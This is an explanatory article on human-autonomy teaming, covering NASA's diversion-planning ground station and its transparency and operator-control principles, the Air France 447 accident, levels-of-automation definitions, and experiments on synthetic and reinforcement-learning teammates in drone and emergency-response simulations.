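# Human-autonomy teaming: treating autonomous agents as teammates rather than tools

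## Why automation came to be treated as a teammate

Human-autonomy teaming (HAT) is an approach to designing machines that share work with people. Its advocates want a machine to have its own part in a job, show people what it is doing and why, and take direction as it works, much as a human colleague would. The approach comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and most of the research concerns aircraft, drones and military command.

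The term "human-autonomy teaming" covers two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that certain design features, such as a display of the machine's reasons, help people work with it. The second is that people do better work with a machine they regard as a teammate.

### Four failures of automation

Jay Shively's group at NASA's Ames Research Center developed human-autonomy teaming (HAT) for aviation to address four failures of ordinary automation, which Shively set out in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)* (2021). Automation is brittle. It works in the conditions its designers foresaw but needs a person to step in at the limits of those conditions. It is also opaque, because its displays do little to help people follow what it is doing. People's trust in it is often miscalibrated, so they rely on it where it is weak or ignore it where it works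 well. Finally, people who only supervise automation fall out of the loop, losing track of events and then having to take over when the automation can't handle the situation.

Such people lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The remedy for miscalibrated trust is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. In *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017) paired each of the four failures with a remedy and described the aim as more trust in automation when it is appropriate and less when it is not.

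Better engineering alone does not solve these problems. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. An operator whose system fails once a year gets very little practice at catching failures. Shively blames the way the person and the automation are arranged. Usually the automation sits between the person and the aircraft, so the person knows the aircraft only through the automation. In a team, both would operate the aircraft and communicate with each other.

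The loss of Air France flight 447 shows these failures occurring together. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. France's accident investigators, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the next four minutes and 23 seconds. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, and the flight controls went into a back-up mode. No message on the cockpit's fault display clearly indicated that the measured speeds were inconsistent. The captain had left to rest eight minutes earlier, and the two copilots learned that something was wrong from the autopilot disconnection alarm, which surprised them.

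The left-hand display showed a false speed for 29 seconds. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped, although the stall had become worse, because the aircraft's computers discard the readings it depends on when measured speed falls below 60 knots. When the copilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling, and all 228 people on board died.

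This sequence clearly shows brittleness, opacity and lost awareness. The role of trust is less clear. The BEA thought that the copilots might have taken the first, very brief stall warnings for false alarms, in which case they ignored a system that was right. Its investigators also found that neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, causes that have little to do with the design of automation. Still, the BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, put lost situation awareness above every other factor in an account that the Flight Safety Foundation published.

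### From "team players" to the single-pilot airliner

The idea of a machine as a team member is older than the term HAT. In *Making intelligent systems team players*, Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues (1991) examined NASA programs that diagnosed faults in aerospace systems as they occurred. They treated the program and its operator, such as an astronaut or a ground flight controller, as a team. David Woods of Ohio State University, a co-author, continued developing the idea through the 1990s, when machines that could fill the role hardly existed. In 2004 he joined Gary Klein and others in setting out what teamwork with automation would require. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later drew three requirements from that work: teammates must be able to predict one another, maintain a common understanding, and redirect and adapt to one another.

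The idea of automation as a teammate returned at NASA's Ames Research Center through a question about staffing. In 2012 NASA convened a meeting on whether an airliner could fly with only one pilot. A second pilot shares the workload and is a safeguard if the other makes a mistake or falls ill. Participants identified two possible substitutes, more automation on board and more help from people on the ground, and NASA's researchers started with help from the ground.

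In their first experiment, ten two-pilot crews dealt with in-flight problems that forced them to divert to another airport, sometimes side by side and sometimes at separate stations. When separated, the pilots could not see each other's hands or exchange a nod, and they became unsure who was flying, whether the other was entering a new altitude, and whether a job was finished. Separation had weakened their shared mental model, the compatible understanding among team members of the task, the situation and one another's roles and abilities. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) explain in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that such a model is valuable because it lets people anticipate what a teammate will do and need. It includes a picture of the present moment, as situation awareness does, but also lasting knowledge, such as who handles the radio.

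The researchers then built displays that showed each pilot's current responsibilities and tested them with 18 more crews. With the displays, crews talked more and shared more information relevant to their decisions. In a third experiment, with 35 airline pilots, some participants had been following a flight from the ground before it got into trouble, while others received it only afterward, with a one-line message. The two groups performed equally well. This suggests that good displays can bring a person back into the loop fairly quickly, at least when that person is a trained pilot on the ground with no other aircraft to look after.

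Automation caused more trouble. By the fourth experiment, the ground station included a planner that recommended diversion airports and rated the risks of each. Five dispatchers and five pilots used it to manage a fleet of aircraft, making about six diversions in each hour-long session. They liked advice they could check. One praised the planner because users could compare its advice with the airport's own weather broadcast. The risk ratings were harder to check. A participant who could not tell whether the planner was putting weather, distance or time first relied on personal judgment instead, without knowing whether the planner was right.

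To fix this, the researchers turned to crew resource management as a model. This training, developed in aviation over some forty years, teaches flight crews to say what they are doing and why, pool what they know, and be clear about who makes the final decision. NASA's group applied those habits to software as transparency, two-way communication and operator control. It was uncertain from the start how far the comparison with a crew would apply. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues listed shared goals, a shared language, trust and, with a question mark, "shared fate" among the characteristics of a human-autonomy team.

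### Where a tool ends and a teammate begins

Autopilots fly aircraft for hours at a time, but hardly anyone calls them teammates. Lyons and colleagues contrast an autopilot with an autonomous drone that replaces a fighter pilot's wingman. The pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases. The pilot sets the autopilot's heading, much as a passenger selects a floor in a lift, and can easily verify what it does. The drone, however, has to choose its own actions in a fight, and the pilot has to trust that it will help.

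*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020; usually cited as O'Neill et al.), a review of 76 studies, sets a more formal boundary. It defines a human-autonomy team as people and autonomous agents working interdependently toward a common goal, with each agent filling a distinct role that a person would otherwise have to fill. An autonomous agent is a computer system that can propose or take actions on its own initiative. To qualify, a system must reach at least level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced in 1978. The scale runs from level 1, where a person does everything, to level 10, where the machine decides everything and ignores the person.

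*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment whose task illustrates the difference between a tool and a teammate. One person oversees four simulated drones that photograph soldiers, and someone has to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or not a target.

| Level | What the drone does | What the operator does | Place in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
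| 4 | Suggests a label | Chooses a label and confirms it | Tool |
| 5 | Selects a label and waits | Approves or changes it; without approval nothing happens | Partial autonomy |
| 6 | Selects a label and applies it after a short delay | Can veto it before the delay runs out | Partial autonomy |
| 7 | Applies the label, then informs the operator | Learns of it afterwards | High autonomy |

Rebensky and colleagues tested versions of levels 1, 4, 5 and 7. They called the level 7 version "veto" because the operator could review and change a drone's label, but on the scale a veto before the machine acts belongs to level 6. Condition names in this literature do not reliably describe what the machine did.

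The line is drawn at level 5 because that is where the machine starts to take the initiative. A level 4 machine offers advice and leaves the action to the person, while a level 5 machine proposes an action that it is ready to carry out. In the drone task, though, the only change is that a menu already has an answer selected when the operator opens it, which is a small difference for separating a tool from a teammate. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, object that the scale is too coarse for complex human-machine work and leaves out the human side. They point to four conditions from the National Academies that concern the person, who must be able to anticipate the machine's behavior, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its output, and control it. A system at level 4 could meet all four conditions even if one at level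 9 met none.

O'Neill's group defines a human-autonomy team as one in which the agent has initiative, works interdependently with people, and is recognised by them as a member of the team. By this definition, the same software could be a teammate for one crew and a tool for another. Lyons and colleagues take a similar view, arguing that the difference between automation and autonomy depends on the observer's perception, since every machine runs an algorithm. There is some evidence that how people work with a machine affects how they perceive it. In a 1996 experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, people who worked interdependently with a computer saw it as more like themselves and thought its information better. They also conformed to it more, which is no benefit when the computer is wrong.

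The requirement that people regard the machine as a teammate is also hard to meet. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on teams of people and AI, reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate. The requirement makes it difficult to study whether regarding a machine as a teammate improves the work, because the comparison group would be people who use the same machine but regard it as a tool, and by this definition they are not in a human-autonomy team.

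NASA's researchers drew the boundary more loosely. In one of their scenarios, a sensor that detects a fuel imbalance counts as a tool. Once the pilot asks the onboard automation to diagnose the fault, Shively and colleagues treat the automation as an agent, and the pilot then hands it control of the fuel system. Their own diversion planner is near the lower limit of the stricter definition. It ranks airports and explains the ranking, but the operator always executes the choice, so the planner is at level 3 or 4 for that decision. Only the tasks that the operator delegates to it under an agreed plan come closer to level 5. Shively later described agreements, reaching up to level 7, under which an agent might offer options, act unless the operator vetoes, or act and then report. He acknowledged that the systems his laboratory had built by 2021 were perhaps "automation, not AI".

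## How a person and a machine share a decision: NASA's diversion planner

NASA's diversion planner is called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* describes how Brandt, Lachter and colleagues rebuilt a ground station around the planner to follow three tenets. Transparency means the automation shows its reasons in terms operators already use. Two-way communication means the person and the machine can exchange information about goals and reasons. Operator-directed execution means the operator decides who does what and takes the final step.

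### One diversion, step by step

The operator works on the ground, much like an airline dispatcher, and follows up to 30 aircraft. A list in the center of the station shows each flight's call sign, route, expected arrival time and number of people on board. Software checks every flight for bad weather ahead, deviations from the cleared path, faults on board and warnings that the pilot has not acknowledged. It marks a flight in red if the problem needs attention at once, amber if it can wait and green if the message is only advisory. Each alert also shows whether the operator or someone else, such as the pilot, is responsible for acting.

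Suppose a passenger on one of the 30 flights falls ill. The operator and the pilot agree by radio that the flight has to divert, and the operator selects "Medical Emergency" from a menu of 13 plays. A play is a named plan, agreed in advance, that sets out what the person and the machine will each do when the operator calls it. Calling this one starts the planner with priorities suited to a medical case and opens a checklist with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue.

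The operator directs the work mainly through plays. Because the operator names the plan, the software does not have to guess what the operator wants, and such guessing is a common source of trouble in automation that adapts by itself. Lachter and colleagues saw another advantage in plays, which let people settle priorities and responsibilities beforehand, when nobody is in a hurry.

The planner then returns a ranked list of airports. In the original ground station, that list was nearly all the operator saw. The new version adds a table showing risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical care for each airport, along with each factor's weight in the ranking. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, the planner ranks Cheyenne, Wyoming, first because there is a trauma center three nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma center is farther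 from the runway. The operator can see from the table why Denver ranks lower, which is what NASA's group meant by transparency. Pilots had found the planner's numerical scores misleading, so the new table gives distances in miles and descriptions in ordinary English.

Two-way communication happens mostly through a row of sliders above the table, one for each weight. An operator who thinks that time in the air matters more than the drive to the hospital can raise the weight on arrival time, run the planner again and see whether Denver moves to the top. The operator can also ask for a rating of an airport that the planner left off its list. These "what if" questions allow only a rather narrow exchange. The sliders cover only factors that the planner already considers, so an operator can't use them to report that a hospital has no heart specialist on duty. When Shively restated the principle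 of two-way communication in 2021, he included giving the machine information it lacks and asking for its confidence level.

Once the operator and the pilot agree on an airport, the operator sends the new route to the cockpit by data link, and the pilot asks air traffic control to approve it. The operator can then return the flight to green or watch it more closely. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues give the rule behind this last step in *Human-Automation Teaming*: operators may delegate tasks to the automation, but only a person can execute the final action.

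### Why the safest airport may be the wrong one

The need for sliders is easier to see in the planner's predecessor, which had none. NASA built the Emergency Landing Planner between 2007 and 2012 for the crews of badly damaged aircraft. It took every runway within 150 miles, treated bad weather and high ground as obstacles, searched for a path to each runway, estimated the risk of each path and listed the results in order, all in less than ten seconds. Lachter and colleagues give its formula for one leg of a route:

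P_leg = (P_stable × P_wx^S)^D

P_stable is the probability of safely completing one nautical mile of stable flight, and P_wx is the same probability in light weather. Lachter and colleagues leave S and D undefined, but the formula makes sense if S is the severity of the weather and D is the distance in nautical miles. On this reading, worse weather lowers the probability of safely completing each mile, and a longer leg multiplies that probability by itself more times. The planner multiplied the scores of all the legs to score the route. It scored the landing similarly, multiplying probabilities for cloud ceiling and visibility on the approach, and for the runway's length, width, surface and crosswind.

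Suppose, using invented numbers, that P_stable is 0.9999 and P_wx is 0.9995. One airport is 60 miles away through weather of severity S = 3. Another is 120 miles away in clear air, so S is 0 and the weather term drops out.

| Airport | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Near, in bad weather | (0.9999 × 0.9995³)^60 | about 0.908 |
| Far, in clear air | 0.9999^120 | about 0.988 |

The far airport ranks higher even though it is twice the distance, which is sensible for a damaged aircraft. But if the aircraft is sound and a passenger has had a heart attack, the formula doesn't account for the harm the delay could do to the patient. At 450 knots, the far airport takes eight minutes longer to reach.

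That alone does not make the near airport the right choice. Read literally, a score of 0.908 means a 9% chance that the flight goes wrong, which nobody would accept for the sake of one patient. But the invented numbers greatly exaggerate the danger of flying. If both probabilities were a hundred times closer to 1, the scores would be about 0.9990 and 0.9999. The far airport would still score higher, but by less than one chance in a thousand, and the eight-minute difference could reasonably make the near airport the better choice, especially if it had a cardiac unit close by.

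The later planner added medical care to its criteria, along with maintenance, passenger facilities and connecting flights. This helps, but it doesn't settle how much extra risk eight minutes are worth. That depends on the patient, and the people on board have more information about the patient than the planner does. Lachter's group counted both heart attacks and lacerations as medical emergencies, and one preset set of weights can't suit every case of either, so the operator has to be able to tell the planner what matters this time. NASA's group also hoped this would make the system less brittle, because a person would contribute their judgment before the automation reached its limits.

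### Observability, predictability and directability

NASA's group took its tenets from the training of cockpit crews. Other researchers had reached similar requirements by studying joint activity, in which people coordinate interdependent actions. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) call for an agreement to work together, as well as prediction, direction and shared knowledge. Anyone who can no longer keep to the agreement has to signal it. In their traffic example, a driver rushing someone to the hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that the car will no longer behave as they expect.

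*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned these ideas into three properties engineers can build into a machine. Observability means teammates can see an agent's state, progress and intentions. Predictability means they can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means they can redirect its goals, priorities or actions during the work. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) finds all three in a robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum's app shows the owner a map of clean and dirty areas (observability), estimates how long the job will take (predictability) and lets the owner schedule it (directability).

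None of these terms appears among NASA's original tenets, but they fit the diversion planner fairly well.

| Property | Nearest features of the planner | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The table of factors and weights; the automation's tasks on the checklist | These show the planner's reasoning to the operator but tell the planner nothing about how busy the operator is |
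| Predictability | Plays, which settle in advance who does what | Operators did not always understand the goal of a play |
| Directability | The choice of play; the sliders | The sliders change the weight of a factor but cannot add a new one |

Shively divides transparency into three levels: what the system is doing, why it is doing it, and what the operator can expect next. The first concerns observability and the third predictability, while knowing the reasons helps with both. A dispatcher who knows that the planner favors airports near hospitals can make sense of the present ranking and guess how it will rank airports for the next sick passenger.

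Johnson and colleagues also use a different method, starting from interdependence, the relationships that people and machines rely on to manage what they need from one another. Some of these needs are unavoidable because one party lacks an ability the job requires. Others are optional opportunities to do the job better, such as a warning or a report that someone is running late. Johnson's team thinks that how well teams handle this optional help often separates great ones from good ones.

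Their method breaks a job into tasks and identifies who could perform each one, how reliably, and who could usefully support them. The results go into a color-coded table, where green, for example, marks a performer who can do the task alone. For a diversion, the table would list the planner as the main performer for comparing dozens of runways in seconds, with the operator supporting it where its data is incomplete. The pilot and the operator would judge how urgent a patient's condition is, and the planner could contribute little. A designer could then work out what each party needs to see or change at each step. This gives more guidance than a general instruction to be transparent, which doesn't help the designer decide what to leave off the screen.

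That omission matters because a display can show too much. Johnson and colleagues want only as much observability, predictability and directability as the work requires. Shively similarly warns that too little transparency confuses or misinforms pilots, while too much overloads them. The right amount also depends on how much time the reader has. A dispatcher avoiding a storm an hour ahead can study six factors for each airport, while a pilot with a fire in the wheel well may want only the name of the best runway.

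By 2021 Shively had added two principles to NASA's original three. Shared situation awareness means that the person and the machine have the same understanding of how the system works, what is affecting it from outside and what is happening now. This is close to the shared knowledge that Klein's group had asked for. Shively listed how to ensure and measure it as unanswered questions. Meaningful human control means that people can make informed choices in time to change the outcome. A red button for switching the machine off is not enough. Shively proposed measuring this control by asking operators whether they had enough options, time and information, a workable display and a low enough workload.

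By that standard, a person can have the final say and still lack meaningful control. For example, an operator might have to approve every diversion but get only ten seconds to decide and no reasons for the recommendation.

### What happened when dispatchers and pilots used it

NASA's group first tested the teaming features with four dispatchers and two airline pilots. After three and a half hours of training, each participant managed the ground station for two 50-minute sessions, one with the features and one without, and made about six diversions per session. Both versions had the planner and its ranked list. The HAT version added the table, the sliders and an electronic checklist, while the basic version had a paper checklist.

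All six preferred the HAT station. Their average score was 8.5 on a scale from 1 (preferred the basic station) to 9 (preferred the HAT station). They rated their workload during the sessions at 1.7 with the features and 2.3 without, on a scale from 1 to 5. The p-value was .07, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the features made no difference. That result is suggestive, but it is weak evidence because only six people took part.

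Most of the other comparisons in the post-session questionnaires were also inconclusive. The clearest result was that operators felt more confident in the diversions they had chosen, rating their confidence 7.8 out of 9 with the features and 6.3 without. They were hardly more willing to follow the planner's advice without hesitation, and one said the planner still "needs some TLC to be trusted."

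The features also slowed people down. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues found that the same six operators took an average of 101 seconds to change a flight plan with the features and 64 without. Operators also spent about twice as long looking at the planner with them. Strybel's team left open whether the extra time led to better decisions, so the operators' greater confidence may or may not have been justified. When five teams of pilots tried the old Emergency Landing Planner in 2010, in simulated flights with damaged aircraft, their decisions in bad weather were much faster and somewhat better. A ranked list alone can evidently save time, but some of that saving may disappear when people stop to examine the reasons.

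When a fire broke out in a lavatory, five of the six operators used the sliders to change the weight on distance, which suggests that the preset weight was wrong for that emergency and that the sliders worked as intended. In the medical emergency, only one operator changed anything. The preset may have suited the other five, or they may have been too busy to question it.

It is hard to tell which feature operators were responding to. One operator recalled being so busy without the HAT features that they forgot to look at the paper checklist, but an electronic checklist solves that problem whether or not the machine is a teammate. The published accounts also disagree about what the basic version showed. Brandt and colleagues say a window on its map gave reasons for the recommended airport, while Strybel and colleagues say the window showed only the airport's recorded weather and runway broadcast.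 If Brandt's account is right, the test compared two levels of transparency, because the basic version also explained its recommendations.

Some parts of the design did not work well. Voice commands were unreliable, and the spoken alerts talked over the operator and the pilot. The plays were checklists that could not branch when circumstances changed. Shively (2017) concluded in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* that the data suggested potential disadvantages of HAT as well as advantages.

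NASA's researchers next put the planner, the alerts and the plays on a tablet in a Boeing 737 simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew six short flights, three with the teaming features and three without. An emergency of varying severity began about four minutes into each flight. Without the features, pilots saw four recommended airports but no reasons, and had to look up the procedures on paper.

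These pilots also preferred the HAT version, but their ratings showed no difference in situation awareness, workload or trust, and they took almost exactly as long to resolve the emergencies with the features as without. This test was larger than the one with six operators, and it provides no evidence that the features reduce workload. One possible reason is that many pilots barely used them. Five of the twelve never moved a slider, and two more did so in only one flight. The pilots had received little training on the tools, and they may have less time for "what if" questions in an emergency than dispatchers do at their desks.

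In the most serious emergencies, four pilots took the planner's first choice when they could see its reasons, and six did when they could not. These numbers are too small to show a trend. Even a clear drop could be good or bad, depending on whether the advice the pilots rejected was sound.

The abstract of the paper by Battiste and colleagues is more favorable than these results. It reports that the pilots found diversions easier and their workload lower. That may reflect the pilots' comments, but their workload ratings do not support it. The abstract also says the features produced calibrated trust, which a questionnaire about trust in general cannot establish. Testing that would require a planner that was sometimes wrong and a count of how often pilots followed its good and bad advice.

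## What experiments with mixed teams found

NASA's tests compared two versions of a workstation for one person, so they could not show how well a machine does in a crew, where it has to keep several people informed and act on what they tell it. Nancy Cooke, who had studied all-human drone crews in laboratory simulations since the late 1990s, tested this by giving one of a crew's three jobs to a computer program.

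### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a task in which a crew of three flies a simulated drone and photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each target, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer sets the camera. They communicate only by typed messages. For each photo, the navigator first tells the pilot about the next target, then the pilot and photographer negotiate a speed and altitude, and finally the photographer reports whether the picture came out. If the navigator's message is late, the drone may reach the target before the pilot and photographer have agreed on a speed and altitude.

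The Air Force Research Laboratory built the synthetic pilot with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory and reasoning. The program had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could interpret misspelled messages. Ten crews flew with the synthetic pilot, ten with a novice human pilot, and ten with an expert, one of the experimenters, who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. The navigators and photographers in all 30 crews were newcomers. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. Crews started each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for missed targets, slow photography and time spent in an alarm state.

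| Average | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Crew's efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The mission scores of the synthetic and novice crews did not differ reliably (p = .18). The synthetic crews were reliably worse on efficiency, which reflects how long the drone had to stay near a target to get a good photo. The synthetic pilot's own score was also well below the novices'. A crew could do tolerably well with a weak pilot partly because the pilot's score, unlike the crew's, directly penalized straying off course and flying the route in the wrong order.

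In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir and colleagues concluded that a synthetic agent might be able to serve as a full-fledged teammate, but that teamwork with such agents needed further advances. The mission scores support the first point less than they appear to, because a comparison with ten crews of each kind could easily miss a real difference. The synthetic crews' scores also fell between the first and fifth missions, while the expert crews improved and the novice crews stayed about level.

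In 120 test runs flying the drone with simple software partners in the other two seats, the synthetic pilot had scored 889, well above the human novices. With people in those seats, it scored 608, and its results varied about three times as much as the novices' did.

Cooke and colleagues looked for the cause in the crews' messages, distinguishing between pushing information (telling a teammate something before being asked) and pulling it (having to ask). Crews with the synthetic pilot sent the fewest status updates and had to repeat requests most often. In the other crews, questions about one another's status fell over the day, from 14.2 to 7.4 per mission with a novice pilot and from 17.9 to 12.7 with an expert, presumably because teammates learned what the others would need. In crews with the synthetic pilot, the number barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.8.

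The synthetic crews volunteered too little information, but they also asked the fewest questions of any group, so the counts only partly support Cooke's team's description of this pattern as more pulling than pushing. The synthetic pilot could not follow the full range of ordinary language, so the researchers gave its human teammates message templates, which today's language models would not require. The templates made the pilot's job easier but may have discouraged the casual questions and updates that human crews exchange.

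The synthetic pilot also failed outright in four of its 50 missions, when it stopped interacting with its crew even though their messages were clear and on time. The researchers filled in the missing scores with statistical estimates. This is standard practice, but these scores were missing because the synthetic pilot had stopped working, so the average of 293 probably overstates how well the synthetic crews performed.

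The missions also tested how crews handled surprises, called "roadblocks," such as a new target that was not in the plan. The odds of overcoming one were about four times as high for expert crews as for novice crews. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on aviation research, reports that human-autonomy teams respond significantly worse to such events and attributes this to the agents' lack of anticipation. Cooke's results support this only when the synthetic crews are compared with expert crews. The synthetic crews overcame somewhat fewer roadblocks than the novice crews, but that difference could have been due to chance.

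### Is team cognition shared knowledge or interaction?

The synthetic pilot's trouble with people is relevant to an older dispute about what makes a team good at thinking together. Many researchers equate team cognition with shared knowledge, and think a crew works smoothly because its members have a shared mental model. In Cooke's theory, interactive team cognition, the interaction itself is the cognition. By this theory, if the navigator passes on the altitude limit a minute late, the crew's cognition has failed even if its members know everything they need to.

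The two theories call for different measurements. Shared knowledge can show up on a test that each member takes alone, whereas interaction has to be observed while the crew is working. Cooke's group calculates a coordination score for each target from the times of three events:

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

I is the time when the navigator gives the information, N is when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and F is when the photographer gives feedback. Suppose these happen at minutes 0, 2 and 3. The score is (3 − 0) ÷ (3 − 2), or 3. If the navigator gives the information only at minute 2.5, after the negotiation, the score drops to 0.5. Any score above 1 means the information came before the negotiation, as it should. Cooke's group also tracks how the score changes from one target to the next, to see how stable a crew's coordination is.

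The fall from 889 to 608 fits the interaction theory, since the pilot's knowledge of flying was the same with both sets of partners. But it does not refute the shared-knowledge theory, because the pilot may have lacked a model of what its human teammates needed and when, which is the sort of knowledge a shared mental model contains.

An earlier experiment by Cooke, with 20 all-human crews, supports the interaction theory somewhat better. After the first and fifth missions, crew members rated how closely pairs of terms such as "altitude" and "shutter speed" were related. The crews performed better over the missions, but their ratings did not become reliably more alike or more accurate. They seem to have learned to work together without sharing more knowledge of the task. The evidence is modest, because the questionnaire repeated one term and left out another, and 20 crews may be too few to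 reveal a small change.

The interaction theory shifts a designer's attention from what the machine knows to what it tells people and when. Later work suggests that the order of messages matters too. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, the 2026 review of research on teams of people and AI, describes a 2024 study of remotely piloted aircraft in which good teams kept to a stable sequence of who communicated with whom. Rigid timing did not separate them from poor teams.

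### A task where the machines won

In *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) reported nearly the opposite result from a different experiment. It used NeoCITIES, a simulation in which three players handle emergencies in a fictional city. One player controls the police, one the fire service and one the hazardous-materials unit. Many emergencies need vehicles from more than one player, often in a particular order. The penalty for each emergency is proportional to its difficulty and to the share of the available time the team takes to deal with it.

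The agents learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favor those that earn a reward. One model was trained on all three roles over 200,000 simulated runs. The researchers recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and formed ten all-human teams, ten with one agent and ten with two. Another ten teams had only agents. Every team played five rounds of five minutes.

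The mixed teams scored about twice as high as the all-human teams and 17% lower than the AI-only teams. Scores did not differ reliably between mixed teams with one agent and those with two.

People rated mixed teams lower than all-human teams on perceived team cognition, which covered shared knowledge, trust and interaction. On a 100-point scale, all-human teams averaged 74.8, teams with one agent 43.8 and teams with two agents 43.0. The paper's abstract reports that mixed teams scored 58% lower than all-human teams, but these averages show a difference of about 42%.

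Some of that gap came from the questionnaire. People rated whether their teammates tried to express opinions and showed good listening skills, but the agents could not send chat messages, so low ratings for them were accurate. McNeese and colleagues also found that teams with higher ratings for interaction tended to score lower. The all-human teams had both the highest ratings and the lowest scores, which is enough to produce this pattern, so it does not show that feeling like a team harms performance.

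Situation awareness scores were high in every team that included an agent, but the experiment based them on whether the right vehicles arrived in the right order and close together in time. A team made up entirely of software could score well on this measure without any awareness of the situation.

Differences in how teammates communicated help reconcile the results of the drone and city experiments. A drone crew had to negotiate by text for every target, and the synthetic pilot was poor at conversation. In NeoCITIES, players could follow one another's vehicles on a shared map, so an agent could coordinate with people by sending a fire truck where everyone could see it. This observability, one of the properties Johnson's team wanted engineers to build into machines, made up for the lack of speech. In a 2025 study described in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, people and AI also performed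 better when they shared a view of the same workspace than when their information was kept apart, and the people reported more trust.

The agents also differed in skill. The synthetic pilot was worse at its job than a human novice, while the NeoCITIES agents were far better at theirs than their human teammates. Those people played for 25 minutes and earned $3. Replacing a beginner with an expert would probably improve the score whether the expert was a person or a program. The AI-only teams did best, so the NeoCITIES experiment is better evidence for automating this game than for mixing people and machines, and it doesn't show that the people contributed anything the agents lacked.

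### What two reviews found

The review that set the boundary between tool and teammate at level 5 covered 76 studies published up to 2020. All of them used simulations, and 45 paired one person with one agent. The most consistent finding was that reliable agents helped. Results for transparency were mixed, as NASA's were. The review also found that all-human teams usually did better than mixed ones.

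Cooke's experiment agrees with that last finding on some measures but not others. The novice crews processed each target more efficiently than the crews with a synthetic pilot, and their pilots flew better. Their mission scores were 44 points lower, but that difference was too small to show which crews did better overall. In the NeoCITIES experiment, published after the review, teams with agents outperformed all-human teams. The finding that all-human teams do better is therefore best read as a description of the agents researchers had by 2020, many of which did their jobs poorly. A more lasting weakness of the research is that a large share of the teams studied were pairs. In a pair, the agent never has to decide which of several people needs a piece of information, a task the synthetic pilot did poorly.

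*From testbeds to high-stakes work* updates the evidence with 104 studies from 2015 to 2025. It no longer gives a general ranking of mixed and all-human teams, since some mixed teams did better than all-human teams and others did worse, especially on harder tasks. The review did not formally grade the quality of the studies, so a small experiment with students could carry as much weight as a large one with professionals. Games were the setting for 19% of the research.

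The newer review also qualifies the finding about reliability. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, an update that made an AI more accurate could make the team worse, because people had learned when the old version tended to fail and the new version failed in different situations. A designer who looked only at the AI's accuracy would miss this loss of predictability.

The effects of transparency vary. In one robotics experiment, explanations helped novices but slowed experts. Under time pressure, people sometimes relied on an AI's suggestions even while rating it less useful. The review concludes that transparency works best when it helps people judge when to trust the system, a narrower aim than telling them as much as possible.

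### Does it help to call the machine a teammate?

Most of these experiments changed the machine or the makeup of the team. To test whether thinking of a machine as a teammate helps in itself, researchers have to keep the machine the same and change what people believe about it.

Walliser and colleagues (2019) found that when people treated their partner as a teammate instead of a tool, they felt better about working together and behaved more like a team, but did not perform better. In a second experiment, people set goals and clarified roles with their partner before starting, which improved their feelings, behavior and performance.

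Together, the two results suggest that the practical side of teaming matters more than calling the agent a teammate. People who agree on goals and roles know what to expect and what to do, much as they did with NASA's plays. An earlier experiment by Walliser's group, in 2017, is consistent with this. Teams did better when the person and the agent depended on each other for the outcome, which is a matter of how the work is arranged, whatever the agent is called.

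Cooke's laboratory ran an experiment with 20 all-human crews. The researchers told the navigators and photographers in half the crews that their pilot was a computer, and told those in the other half that the pilot was a person at another site. The two groups performed almost identically, averaging 256 when they expected a computer and 259 when they expected a person.

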